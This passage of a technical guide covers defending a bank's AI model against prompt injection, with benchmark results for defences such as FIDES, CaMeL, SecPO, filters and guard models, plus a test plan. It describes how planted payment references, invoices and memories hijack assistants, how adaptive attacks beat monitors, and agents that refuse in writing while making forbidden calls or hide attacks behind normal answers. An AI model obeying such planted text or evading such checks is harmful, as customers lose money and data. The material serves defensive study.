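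$$\text{readers}(xy)=\text{readers}(x)\cap\text{readers}(y)$$

$$\text{writers}(xy)=\text{writers}(x)\cup\text{writers}(y)$$

For example, if a draft combines A's balance with text from a landlord's email, the landlord counts as one of the draft's writers but not as one of its permitted readers. One FIDES policy blocks the assistant from sending the draft to the landlord, who is not allowed to see the balance. Another blocks consequential actions, such as payments, if untrusted text influenced the decision to take them.

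FIDES shows trusted fields, such as dates, to the planning model and replaces only untrusted ones with placeholders. Under Das and colleagues' labelling rule, a question about spending could block later payments. FIDES can keep a stranger's payment reference behind a placeholder, so the session remains trusted.

Sometimes the next step depends on the untrusted text, as when A asks the assistant to pay an invoice only if it is overdue. FIDES can limit the quarantined model's answer to yes or no and let the planning model read it. An attacker who plants text in the invoice can then influence the plan only through that answer. A false "yes" can still trigger an early payment, so the bank has to decide which actions may depend on such an answer.

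### Results on AgentDojo's banking tasks

AgentDojo has 16 banking tasks, such as paying a bill from a file, refunding a transfer and updating an address. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by how much the user leaves open. Four requests specify everything. Eleven name the action but leave a detail, such as the amount or the recipient, for the assistant to find. In the last, the user asks the assistant to follow the instructions in a landlord's notice "precisely", so whoever wrote the notice chooses even the action. The sorting involved some judgement, but a banking assistant that never used outside text to fill in payment details would clearly fail many ordinary requests.

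Costa and colleagues ran the banking tasks with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a ready-made attack:

| Design | Successful injections | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 48 | 98.8% |
| Ordinary assistant with policies | 0 | 37.5% |
| Placeholders only, with policies | 0 | 56.3% |
| FIDES without policies | 7 | 65.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 52.5% |

The policies stopped every attack, but FIDES completed only about half the tasks with them in place. Many of the failures were intentional, because the policies should block tasks that tell the assistant to obey a file. The simpler design, which uses only placeholders, appears to do slightly better, but Costa and colleagues attribute some of its successes to guesswork. For example, when asked for the price of a New Year's gift, the model picked the only payment dated 1 January. With o1, a stronger model,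 FIDES completed 56.2% of tasks and the simpler design 33.8%.

In one task, the user tells the assistant to change the account password if any recent transaction looks suspicious. FIDES allowed the change after the model saw a large amount, because the researchers had labelled amounts as trusted. They treated a field as untrusted only if one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. At a real bank, a stranger chooses the amount of any transfer they send, so the bank should base its labels on its own list of fields that outsiders can set.

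Ready-made attacks are also an easy test for a defence. Ma and colleagues instead used a language model to rewrite the planted text over six rounds, guided only by whether each version had worked. CaMeL was still the most effective of ten defences overall, but it reduced completion of harmless tasks more than any other defence on four of the five models.

Choi and colleagues' attacks were harder to stop because they corrupt data without giving instructions. The researchers tested GPT-5.2 on 96 AgentDojo tasks, including banking tasks. Without added defences, 0.2% of 935 ordinary injections succeeded, compared with 49.1% of 108 data attacks.

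| Defence | Successful data attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random suffixes on field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which checks tool calls against rules | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL in strict mode | 0% | 36.5% |

With two models but no label checks, CaMeL let through 25% of the data attacks because the fake records misled the quarantined model. Adding the normal label checks reduced this only to 23.1%. A bug removed the labels from values when the quarantined model extracted them, so the policies treated those values as safe. Strict mode also tracks indirect influence, such as an untrusted value that decides whether a later step runs.

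*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, predicts that CaMeL will complete more tasks as models get better at planning and writing code. Better models should reduce failures caused by poor plans, but they can't complete a task that the policy forbids. Costa and colleagues classify 43.8% of the banking tasks as having steps that depend on what the assistant reads, and strict policies obstruct these tasks most.

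*ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL is also much slower than lightweight defences, since writing a program takes longer than choosing a tool. CaMeLoT adds checks that can run before the plan does, which might catch a forbidden step before the assistant is halfway through a task.

ROPE, a newer design by some of the researchers behind AutoDojo, accepts a sensitive argument only if it can trace the value to the user. It lowered task completion by at most seven percentage points on two of the models tested, far less than CaMeL did. These figures are averages across several kinds of task, so a bank would need to check how ROPE handles an account number that appears only on an invoice.

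### An honest plan with a false account number

Suppose a fraudster broke into Jansen's email and replaced the account number on the invoice before A received it. The invoice contains no hidden text or instructions. The planning model writes the right plan and the quarantined model correctly extracts the account number, but the €480 still goes to the fraudster.

Separating the models doesn't prevent this, because A did ask the assistant to pay the account on the invoice. In the tests of FIDES, the policy for sending money checked whether untrusted text had influenced the decision to pay, but not where the account number came from. Its score of zero successful injections therefore doesn't show that it protects the account number. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could require trusted arguments, but at a bank this would also block every genuine invoice from a new supplier.

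The label is still useful because it lets the payment software detect that the account number came from an uploaded file. The software can then require further checks instead of allowing or denying the payment.

It should first compare the number with A's payment history. If A paid Jansen Boilers in March, ordinary code can detect that the invoice gives a different account. This check needs no model, but it works only for suppliers A has paid before.

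The software can also ask the receiving bank whether the payee's name matches the account. Banks in the euro area have had to offer this check since October 2025, and British banks have a similar one called Confirmation of Payee. If the fraudster's account is in the name K. Smit, the bank will report that "Jansen Boilers" does not match. But the check confirms only who holds the account. A fraudster who can also alter the name on the invoice can write "K. Smit" there and get a match. A hijacked model that fills in the name itself can do the same. A must therefore see the name the software checked and recognise it as that of the firm that repaired the boiler.

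A should see the payment order on a screen that the model cannot write to. The bank's server stores the order, and the app's own code displays the payee, account number, amount and reference line from that stored copy, along with the result of the name check. The screen also shows that the account number came from an uploaded file. The model's explanation of the payment doesn't appear there.

Choi and colleagues used fake tool results to make three coding assistants treat a malicious change to a program as already reviewed. The assistants showed users a permission request before accepting the change, but displayed their mistaken reasoning beside that request, which made the change look safe.

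Finally, A's approval must apply only to this payment. EU payment law generally requires strong customer authentication, which means proof from two of three categories: something the customer knows, such as a password, something the customer has, such as a phone, and something the customer is, such as a fingerprint. For online payments, it also ties the approval to the amount and the payee. One way to do this is for A's phone to compute a code

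$$c=\mathrm{MAC}_k(\text{amount},\ \text{payee account},\ \text{order number})$$

where MAC is a function that nobody can compute without the secret key $k$. The key is stored on A's phone and on the bank's authentication server, out of the assistant's reach. If anything changes the account number after A approves, the server computes a different code and rejects the payment. The fingerprint that A used to open the app can't do this, because it says nothing about a particular payment. But the code protects only what A approved. If A looks at the fraudster's account number and accepts it, the code will be valid.

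The law allows but doesn't require banks to make exceptions, such as for some payments of up to €30 and for payees the customer has marked as trusted. The example bank should not apply the small-payment exception to payments that its assistant creates, because an attacker could use a small payment to send out data.

### Limits, delays and read-only defaults

Limits reduce the damage when A approves a bad payment or one of the checks has a bug. The bank's payment system should enforce them, since a rule in the model's prompt is only more text. If the assistant can pay out at most $L$ per customer in any 24 hours, an attack reaches $n$ customers, and the bank takes $d$ days to notice, the total loss is at most

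$$n\cdot d\cdot L$$

With a daily limit of €200 per customer, an attack that reaches one customer for three days costs up to €600. If a poisoned document reaches 5,000 customers for the same period, the maximum loss is €3 million, whoever bears it under the refund rules. The bank therefore also needs a limit on the assistant's total payments across all customers, and a sudden rise in payments towards that limit should pause the payment tool.

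A delay gives people time to notice an attack. The bank could make A wait a day before the assistant can use a new payee, and send a notice to A's phone right away. A could then call Jansen on a number from an old invoice. The delay should come before A orders the payment, because EU rules require an instant payment to arrive within ten seconds. The delay will annoy customers with urgent bills, so they should still be able to enter the payment themselves in the ordinary form, with its own checks.

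The assistant should start each conversation with only read-only tools. As with the choice of document store, software can decide from A's own typed message whether to add the payment tool, then remove it after one proposal. Costa and colleagues tested a similar idea, in which the model discards unnecessary tools at the start. On the banking tasks, this cut successful injections from 48 to 10. The approach can't stop every injection, because some tasks need the tool that the attacker wants to use.

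Restricting the tool's arguments helps with those tasks. If the model must choose from A's 12 saved payees, as with the rent, planted text can influence at most $\log_2 12\approx 3.6$ bits of that choice, and the worst result is a payment to the wrong person on the list. Only a separate tool for new payees would accept an account number, and it would always trigger the further checks.

With these limits and the earlier controls on memory, the example bank's tools could still do some harm:

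| Tool | What the software enforces | Harm that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| List transactions | A's accounts only, without reference lines where possible | A wrong total or a false statement about a payment |
| Search policies | Approved texts only | An approved text that is itself wrong |
| Save a memory | Fixed fields only | A wrong setting, such as leaving rent out of a total |
| Send a message | The bank's support staff only | An employee acts on an attacker's words, thinking A wrote them |
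| Create a payment | A draft that A must approve, within limits | A approves a payment to a fraudster |

### Approval fatigue

The last row of the table depends on A reading the screen. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests for confirmation cause fatigue and leave room for social engineering, in which an attacker manipulates the person instead of the software. AgentDojo can't measure this because it has no customers reading confirmation screens. If A approves ten payments a month and one in ten years is fraudulent, A will see 1,199 harmless screens for each dangerous one, and most people would stop reading long before seeing that many.

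The bank should therefore ask A for approval less often. Looking up a transaction needs no approval, and neither do transfers between A's own accounts within a limit set by the bank. For regular payments, A can approve the payee and a maximum amount once. What the confirmation screen shows should depend on the risk. A payment to a known account can have a plain screen. For the altered invoice, the app should first show that A last paid Jansen at an account ending in 4471 and that this one ends in 9026.

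Warnings written by a model could mislead reviewers. When Choi and colleagues added a model that checks an assistant's actions, it asked for human review in 14 of 108 data attacks but identified the planted data as the cause in only one of them. In the other 13, a reviewer who followed the model's explanation would have investigated the wrong cause. The facts on the bank's screen should therefore come from the bank's records and the name check.

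An attacker can also prepare A to disregard the warning. The model can't write on the confirmation screen, but it can write in the chat just before the screen opens. A planted message there, like the one in the bunq test, might tell A that Jansen has changed banks and that a failed name check is normal this week. FIDES isn't designed to stop this kind of attack, because the planted text changes only what the assistant says, not which tools it calls.

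The app can cover the chat while the confirmation screen is open and state that the bank never asks customers to ignore a failed name check. Some customers will believe the chat anyway, so when the account is new and the name does not match, the assistant should not offer an approval button. A would then have to leave the chat and enter the payment by hand, preferably after calling Jansen.

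## Choosing filters and models that resist injected instructions

Limiting the assistant's tools reduces the damage planted text can do, but it doesn't stop the assistant from obeying that text. It also does little when a hijacked assistant only writes to the customer, such as with a fake login request or an excuse for a failed name check. To prevent those harms, the bank depends much more on a filter that removes the planted text or a model that ignores it.

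### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting is the easiest method to adopt because it changes only the prompt. It marks outside text and tells the model never to obey anything marked. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions. Delimiting puts symbols before and after the text. Datamarking replaces every space with a rare character, so the marking runs through the whole text. Encoding converts the text to base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, and relies on the model to decode it.

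Three ways of marking document text, delimiting, datamarking and encoding, were tested on 1,000 artificial documents, each containing a command to forget earlier instructions and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the documents without marking, the attack worked on roughly half or more of them. Delimiting halved that rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. Datamarking did not lower the model's scores on four standard language tests. Encoding sharply lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores but had little effect on GPT-4's in most tests.

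An attacker who knows the delimiters can type them too. With datamarking, the software can prevent this by first deleting the marking character from incoming text. Google tried a similar method on Gemini, inserting a special token every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) attributes most of the benefit to the insertions breaking up the attack's tokens, and says the method will probably work poorly in some languages. This could be a problem for a bank, whose payment references may be in dozens of languages.

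### Training the model to respect ranks

The role labels in a format such as Harmony have little effect unless the developer has trained the model to respect them. In this training, known as an instruction hierarchy, the developer creates conversations in which instructions of different ranks conflict, and rewards the answer that follows the higher-ranked one. The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction that agrees with the higher ones.

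Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) warn in *SecPO* against confusing an instruction's relevance to the task with permission from the user. A planted instruction about refunds is relevant when a customer asks about a refund, but the customer never authorised it. The effect of training models to rank instructions by role is hard to isolate, because the large developers combine this training with other safeguards. A bank benefits from it only for text that its programmers have put in a low-ranked role.

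SecAlign trains the model on pairs of answers. The software takes an ordinary example, such as a request to summarise a letter, and inserts an unrelated instruction into the letter. The good answer, $y_w$, is what the original model writes for the clean letter. The bad answer, $y_l$, is what it writes when it carries out the inserted instruction. For any answer $y$ to the request with the altered letter, $x_{\text{inj}}$, the software compares the probability that the model in training would write it with the probability that the original would:

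$$r(y)=\log P_{\text{new}}(y\mid x_{\text{inj}})-\log P_{\text{old}}(y\mid x_{\text{inj}})$$

Training raises this score for the good answer and lowers it for the bad one by minimising

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,r(y_w)-r(y_l)\,]\bigr)$$ The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely the new model must stay to the original. Staying close preserves its other skills. But the original model obeys injections, so staying close to its behaviour on an altered letter also preserves some of that obedience.

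SecPO, published in October 2026, replaces $P_{\text{old}}(y\mid x_{\text{inj}})$ in the score with $P_{\text{old}}(y\mid x_{\text{clean}})$, where $x_{\text{clean}}$ is the request with the clean letter. The new model now has to stay close to what the original does with the clean letter, which is also what a perfectly secure model would do with the altered one. SecPO also trains on stronger attacks. SecAlign's latest version, Meta-SecAlign, used fixed templates, whereas SecPO has another model rewrite each injection, with up to 240 attempts per example. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors for a small Llama model. The researchers then reused the saved attacks to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, with these results:

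| Test on Qwen3.6-27B | Original | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed without an attack | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |
| Success of fixed attacks, AgentDojo | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Success of adaptive attacks, up to 800 attempts, AgentDojo | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| Success of fixed attacks, DTaP (a harder set of agent tasks) | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |

Meta-SecAlign looks almost perfect in the second row but almost useless in the third. On simpler text tasks, SecPO's stronger training attacks alone cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 93.7% to 60.9%, and adding its new formula cut the rate to 13.3%.

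The adaptive AgentDojo test used 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, so 8.8% is seven successes. None of the 80 involved banking. SecPO also trains the model to leave injected content out of its answer. If A asks what a letter from the tax office wants A to do, the model could in principle leave out what A needs to know, so the bank should test for this.

Delayed instructions are another weakness of the older method. Szczepaniak and colleagues found that a SecAlign model refused every instruction to act immediately but followed 11.8% of those meant to take effect after a trigger such as "thanks". A bank can apply this kind of training only to a model whose weights it has. If it rents a model, it depends on the supplier's training.

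### Cleaning the text with another model

A bank can use a model to remove injected instructions from data before any assistant reads it, including an assistant the bank rents. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordinary language model with no special training. The model is asked whether a piece of data contains an injected instruction and, if so, to copy that instruction out. Software then finds the copied words in the data, allowing for small differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes them. One example in the paper is an instruction hidden in a bank customer's transaction history.

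On AgentDojo, four kinds of fixed attack together achieved 54.5% of their goals without a defence and none when GPT-4.1 cleaned the tool results. GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 0.56% of clean tool results. The older GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged 11% and let 6.8% of attacks through, so the choice of cleaning model matters.

DataFilter uses a small Llama model trained for the job. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, took about 19,000 ordinary examples and inserted instructions at random positions. The model receives the user's request $u$ and the data $x$, and learns to output the clean data by minimising

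$$-\log p_\theta(x_{\text{clean}}\mid u,x)$$

DataFilter's training set also includes examples without injected instructions, so the model learns to copy harmless text unchanged. With GPT-4o as the assistant, DataFilter cut the success rate of the most successful fixed attack from 42.5% to at most 1.2%. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 81.4% to 79.4%. In the same test, Wang and colleagues' own version of PromptArmor lowered that share to 72.2% because it sometimes deleted harmless text. DataFilter added about half a second per task.

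For structured records such as transactions, DataFilter cleans each field separately so that the format stays valid. This probably makes it weaker against an instruction split across several payments, like the pair of one-cent transfers in Positive Security's test, because no single field contains all of it.

### Guard models

Guard models only label text, and most are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. They return the probability that a text is an attack, and the bank chooses the threshold above which its software blocks the text. Meta's PromptGuard, a common example, is small and costs very little to run. In Wang and colleagues' test, it reduced the success rate of the strongest fixed attack only from 42.5% to 35.7%, while the share of tasks completed fell by ten percentage points.

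Two other designs detect injected instructions from the model's behaviour. DataSentinel instructs a model deliberately made vulnerable to injection to repeat a secret code and ignore the data. If the model doesn't repeat the code, the data probably contains an injected instruction. MELON runs the assistant twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If both runs make the same tool call, the call probably came from the data rather than the user.

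Studies differ widely on how much DataSentinel disrupts legitimate work. Shi and colleagues found that it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of clean tool results, while Wang and colleagues found that it reduced the share of tasks completed from 81.4% to 36.6%, which they attributed to false alarms. A bank therefore can't assume that a published false-alarm rate will apply to its own system.

Guard models can also check the assistant's answers, which is sometimes easier. The example bank's assistant never has a good reason to ask for a password or a one-time code, so a guard can block every such request without working out whether an attack caused it. The guard has no similar rule for catching a false statement about a fee.

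### Why a hostile payment reference can look harmless

Hines and colleagues point out that a request to transfer fifty dollars to a certain account is harmless when the user types it but an attack when it is hidden in a document. The effect of a payment reference can also depend on what the customer asks. Suppose a stranger sends a customer a small payment with a reference that gives an account number for returned deposits. That line is just part of a record when the customer asks about November spending, but it becomes an instruction about where to send the money when the customer asks the assistant to send back a deposit.

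A genuine tenant or landlord could write exactly the same line. A guard model that receives only the reference gets the same input in each case and has to give the same label, so it will be wrong in some of them. Setting a lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more ordinary references. Suppose a guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless references. A's question brings in 43 of them, so if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

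$$1-0.99^{43}\approx 0.35$$

About one spending question in three would then lose a genuine record or trigger a warning. Even at a 1% false-alarm rate, the guards Szczepaniak and colleagues tested caught at most 52.7% of delayed instructions. Retraining the guards on such instructions helped a lot.

The filter's task is easier if it is also given A's question. When Wang and colleagues trained a version without the user's request, it stopped every fixed attack on AgentDojo, but only by deleting everything that looked like an instruction. Even with the question, the filter can't settle every case, because no model can tell from the payment reference whether the account really belongs to the tenant.

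### The Attacker Moves Second

Most of the results so far come from fixed lists of attacks. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one (Nasr, Carlini et al., *The Attacker Moves Second*). The attackers broke all 12, most with success rates above 90%. The original papers had mostly reported rates near zero.

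All their attacks repeat the same loop of proposing a text, scoring the result, keeping the best attempts and improving them. The researchers ran this loop in four ways:

- Gradient attacks use the model's internal calculations to find which tokens to change. They need access to the weights, and the researchers found them unreliable.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model, which receives a score for each attempt and gradually learns what works.
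- Evolutionary search has a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 tries per target.
- In a competition with $20,000 in prizes, more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand.

The table shows the results of the evolutionary search on AgentDojo, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Protect AI, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are guard models.

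| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74.2% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75.3% |
| Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73.2% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72.2% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39.2% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 58.8% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 57.7% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39.2% |

PIGuard resisted injected instructions best, but with it the assistant completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. The search needed a median of only 13 to 46 attempts before the first success.

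The other five defences did no better. Attacks succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 96% of the time, compared with the 2% originally reported. StruQ, an earlier way of training a model to separate instructions from data, failed in every case, mostly against text that imitated a system message. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge a text's role partly by its style. DataSentinel, which had a reported miss rate near zero, also failed every time. Circuit Breakers and RPO, which protect against jailbreaking, failed in 100% and up to 98% of cases respectively.

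MELON was easier to bypass when the attacking model had a description of how it worked. With a Llama model as the assistant, the search succeeded 76% of the time without that description. Given the description, the attacking model wrote instructions that applied only when the task was not a summary, and the success rate rose to 95%.

People did better than the search software. In 29 settings that both attacked, at least one person succeeded in every setting, while the software succeeded in 69% of them. But hundreds of people worked on these settings, and the software made only one run at each.

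The researchers gave the attacker every advantage, including the guard models' confidence scores, which a bank's app would not reveal. They also left out AgentDojo's banking tasks, which they considered less realistic, and designs such as CaMeL that set the plan before reading any data. Their figures therefore show that these defences can fail against a determined attacker, but don't estimate how often a bank's customers would suffer an attack.

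But a fraudster can get some of the same advantages at a bank. Someone with two accounts can send one-cent payments carrying injected text from one to the other, then ask the assistant about them to see which text works. Eight hundred attempts would cost €8, and the fraudster could then send the text that worked best to strangers.

### What defenders have achieved since

Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of search against the cleaning models. It succeeded 93% of the time against PromptArmor and 83% against DataFilter. They consider an attacker with full knowledge of the system unrealistic but useful as a worst case. Shi and colleagues had reported that PromptArmor withstood adaptive attacks, so the results evidently depend heavily on the strength of the search.

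SecPO is the strongest reply. Chen and colleagues also tested it with an attack method from *PISmith* (2026), which trains a separate attacking model by reinforcement learning. With ten attempts per example, the attack succeeded 94% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 1.8% against SecPO. They argue that this weakens the common view that nobody can rely on a model to be secure, but they do not consider the problem solved. In most of the attacks that still worked, the planted text presented the attacker's goal as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of 140 successes on DTaP, the model also completed the user's task, so a customer would have no obvious sign of trouble.

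They also collected results for commercial models:

| Model | Adaptive attack success | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11.3% | 93.8% | Messaging, travel and office |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.0% | 87.6% | Messaging, travel and office |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 95.9% | Messaging, travel and office |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 98.5% | Banking |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 82.5% | Banking |
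| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 80.8% | Banking |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 100.0% | Banking |

The banking rows come from a different test with different attacks, and the models ran with different amounts of reasoning, so small differences mean little, but large ones matter. GPT-5.5 resisted far better than GPT-5.2, and the three small, cheap models in the table almost always failed. A bank may use such models for secondary jobs that constantly expose them to untrusted text, such as reading invoices or writing memories.

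Developers also publish their own figures in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported no successful injections in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without extra safeguards. At least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 would almost always succeed, so some targets evidently resisted all 200.

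Newer cards report progress. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark by Gray Swan, an outside security company. In coding tasks, adaptive attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against Opus 4.8, according to an agency's summary of the same card (Digital Applied, 2026). *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the next card, finds that resistance to indirect injection improved again.

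Google and OpenAI also reported progress when they announced Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.1 Terra in October 2026. Chen and colleagues worry that such announcements suggest the problem is solved, and they found that security can reduce the number of harmless tasks a model completes. On AgentDyn, a test in which the assistant must adjust its plan to what it reads, Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% of harmless tasks, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5. Much of the shortfall came from unnecessary refusals.

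### A monitor built for financial agents

The defences above mostly judge one text or one answer. An attack on a financial process may instead consist of several steps that each look acceptable. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FINHARNESS*, present a monitor that follows the whole process while it runs. It has three parts:

1. The query monitor scores each message from the user with fixed rules, without a language model. The score rises for large amounts, pressure to hurry, claims of an approval that does not exist, or a sudden move from asking questions to ordering actions.
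2. The tool monitor scores each proposed tool call. It considers how much the tool can change, whether the arguments look unusual, and whether the agent has skipped a check that should come first.
3. The cascade takes the higher of the two scores as the step's risk and adds up the last five steps. If the total exceeds 1.0, a stronger language model judges the call, and otherwise a cheaper one does.

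In one example, a customer seeks approval for a suspicious 20-million-yuan invoice in five steps, each with a risk of 0.22. The total reaches 0.88 after four steps and 1.10 after the fifth, which brings in the stronger judge. If a judge labels a call unsafe, the software blocks it before it runs. In doubtful cases, the software shows the agent which rules the request triggered, and the agent can refuse, change its plan or pass the case to a person.

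Jia and colleagues tested FinHarness on FinVault, a set of financial agent tasks with 107 attacks and 107 legitimate requests:

| Design | Attack success | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the monitor | 38.3% | 41.1% |
| FinHarness | 15.0% | 39.3% |
| FinHarness, always using the stronger judge | 8.4% | 37.4% |

Two general-purpose monitors cut attack success below 3% but approved only 8.4% of legitimate requests. FinHarness therefore offers a much better balance between blocking attacks and approving legitimate requests. It also called the stronger judge 4.7 times less often than the version that always used that judge.

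But even without the monitor, the agent failed to approve almost 59% of legitimate requests, which no bank could accept. Every test used GPT-4o mini, a small and old model, and each case ran once. A newer model might approve more requests and resist more attacks by itself, so the monitor might help less. The researchers also set the rules' weights by hand. An attacker who worked out the weights could try to keep the total below 1.0 by spreading suspicious steps among harmless ones. Adding up risk across steps is worth copying, but a bank would have to measure the benefit with its own model and workflows.

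### What to expect from this layer

Filters and resistant models should stop most crude attacks, including templates that criminals copy from one another. Nasr and colleagues broke guard models but still consider them useful for this purpose. Marking adds almost no overhead, so the bank can use it everywhere. A cleaning model adds half a second, which is justified for uploaded invoices and letters because the assistant has to read the whole text. For payment references, leaving the text out of the context is safer and takes less processing than filtering it.

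The choice of model probably matters more than the choice of filter. The bank should ask suppliers how often adaptive attacks succeed after many attempts against a model with tools like its own, and what share of ordinary tasks the model completes. A single overall score is not enough because results can vary by type of task, as they did between coding and screen use for Opus 4.6. The small models that read documents or write memories need the same test as the model that talks to customers.

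These figures don't give the probability that a customer will lose money, because an attacker chooses the wording, can practise on their own account and can reuse whatever works. The bank should therefore never rely on this layer to keep one customer's records out of another's answers, to decide who receives a payment or to choose which account number to trust. Software outside the model has to do those jobs, and it has to keep working when the filter fails.

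False statements are harder to prevent because there is often no outside way to check them. A better model reduces them, and the bank can display fees and payment details directly from its records. The bank has to accept some risk for the rest. If a new model stops every attack in the bank's tests, the bank can let it answer more kinds of question but should keep the €200 daily payment limit.

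## Testing an assistant and reading the results

A supplier tests its model in different software from the example bank's, and the software can change the results greatly. GPT-5.5 saved 97% of planted memories in one vendor's set-up and 3% in another's, so the bank can't predict from a system card how its own assistant will behave. It has to test the model, prompts, tools and databases together.

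### A test plan for the example bank

The bank builds a copy of the assistant, fills its databases with invented customers and connects the payment tool to a dummy payment system. Each test case combines an attacker's goal, a field that outsiders can write to, and a harmless question that brings the field into the assistant's context. The testers save a snapshot of the databases, run the case and look for changes. They then run the same question without the planted text. If the assistant pays the wrong amount both times, the attack didn't cause the error. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) pairs runs this way in a benchmark for command-line agents.

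| Attacker's goal | Where the planted text goes | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Move A's money | Payment reference, payee name, uploaded invoice | The database holds a payment order that A did not request, or one with the wrong account or amount |
| Read B's records | A's own typing, payment reference | Any of B's data appears in A's context, answers or cache |
| Send A's data out | Pasted email, uploaded invoice | An outgoing message or payment reference contains the data |
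| Steal A's password | Payment reference | The chat window asks for a password or code, or shows a link that is not on the bank's list |
| Plant a memory | Uploaded letter | The memory store holds an entry that A did not ask for |
| Give a false fee | Document store | The fee on the screen differs from the fee table |

Attacks that steal passwords or state false fees do their harm through the text the assistant displays, so for those goals the testers check A's screen. For the other goals, they check the databases and logs to determine whether the attack succeeded.

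Memory tests need many sessions because the dormant instructions in Trojan Hippo Bench still worked after 100 harmless ones. After planting a memory, the testers run 0, 10 or 100 harmless sessions before asking the related question. They record separately whether the assistant saved the memory, recalled it and acted on it, so the bank can see where to add a control. They also move the test system's clock forward to check that memories expire after 90 days. After each case, they restore the memory store so that the planted memory doesn't affect the next result.

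Tests for leaks use pairs of customers, A and B, who get nearly identical mortgage letters. Each of B's records contains an amount or a word that exists nowhere else in the system, so ordinary code can search A's context, answers and cache for those markers. The testers repeat everything with the roles reversed, and add a pair who share one account but also have separate ones.

Some testers should know how the defences work. *The Attacker Moves Second* broke 12 defences this way, so the bank should give these testers the prompts and filter settings and allow them several hundred attempts per goal. They should develop attacks on one set of customer questions and measure them on another, because a text that works for many questions is more dangerous than one that works for only one.

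The plan also needs thousands of harmless requests, including awkward ones, such as a genuine reference line that contains an account number or a tax letter that tells the customer to pay. Somebody has to check that all these requests are harmless, because Jia and colleagues found injected banking instructions in 16 of the 26 supposedly legitimate requests they took from another benchmark's financial tasks.

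### Counting actions instead of refusals

An assistant can refuse a request in writing while still making the forbidden tool call. Counting refusals in its answers needs no access to the databases, but it can miss these cases. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models tools in six regulated fields, including finance, and asked for things the rules forbade. All six models sometimes refused in writing while making the forbidden call. This happened 219 times even when the system prompt told the model to check that each request was authorised.

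*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports the same problem in open-weight models. In 33.6% of their harmful tool calls, the models also wrote a genuine refusal in the same turn. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) likewise finds that how often a model refuses in writing is a poor guide to how safely it acts. These studies used openly harmful requests, not planted text, but in either case a bank that reads only the chat would mistake a written refusal for safe behavior.

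An assistant can also do what the attacker wants while giving an answer that looks normal. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which an attack had to achieve this to succeed. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had made the harmful tool call, and a language model checked that the final answer gave no sign of it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, with at least one success against each of the 13 models. The example bank should record whether A could have noticed each successful attack, because a hidden attack will run for longer.

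The scoring method also affects the result. Across 19 models, Nguyen and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of 19.6% when a language model judged the record of each run, and 15.4% when software checked the final state of the system. The judge counted a run as a success if planted text influenced the agent's actions or decisions, so the higher figure could include attacks that never reached their goal.

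The bank should count both attempted and completed thefts, because completed thefts alone would not show how much it depends on the authorization filter. If the model requests B's transactions and the filter blocks the request, the attack fails even though the model followed the injected instruction. Cartagena and Teixeira found that blocking forbidden calls did not make models attempt fewer of them.

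### FinVault's results

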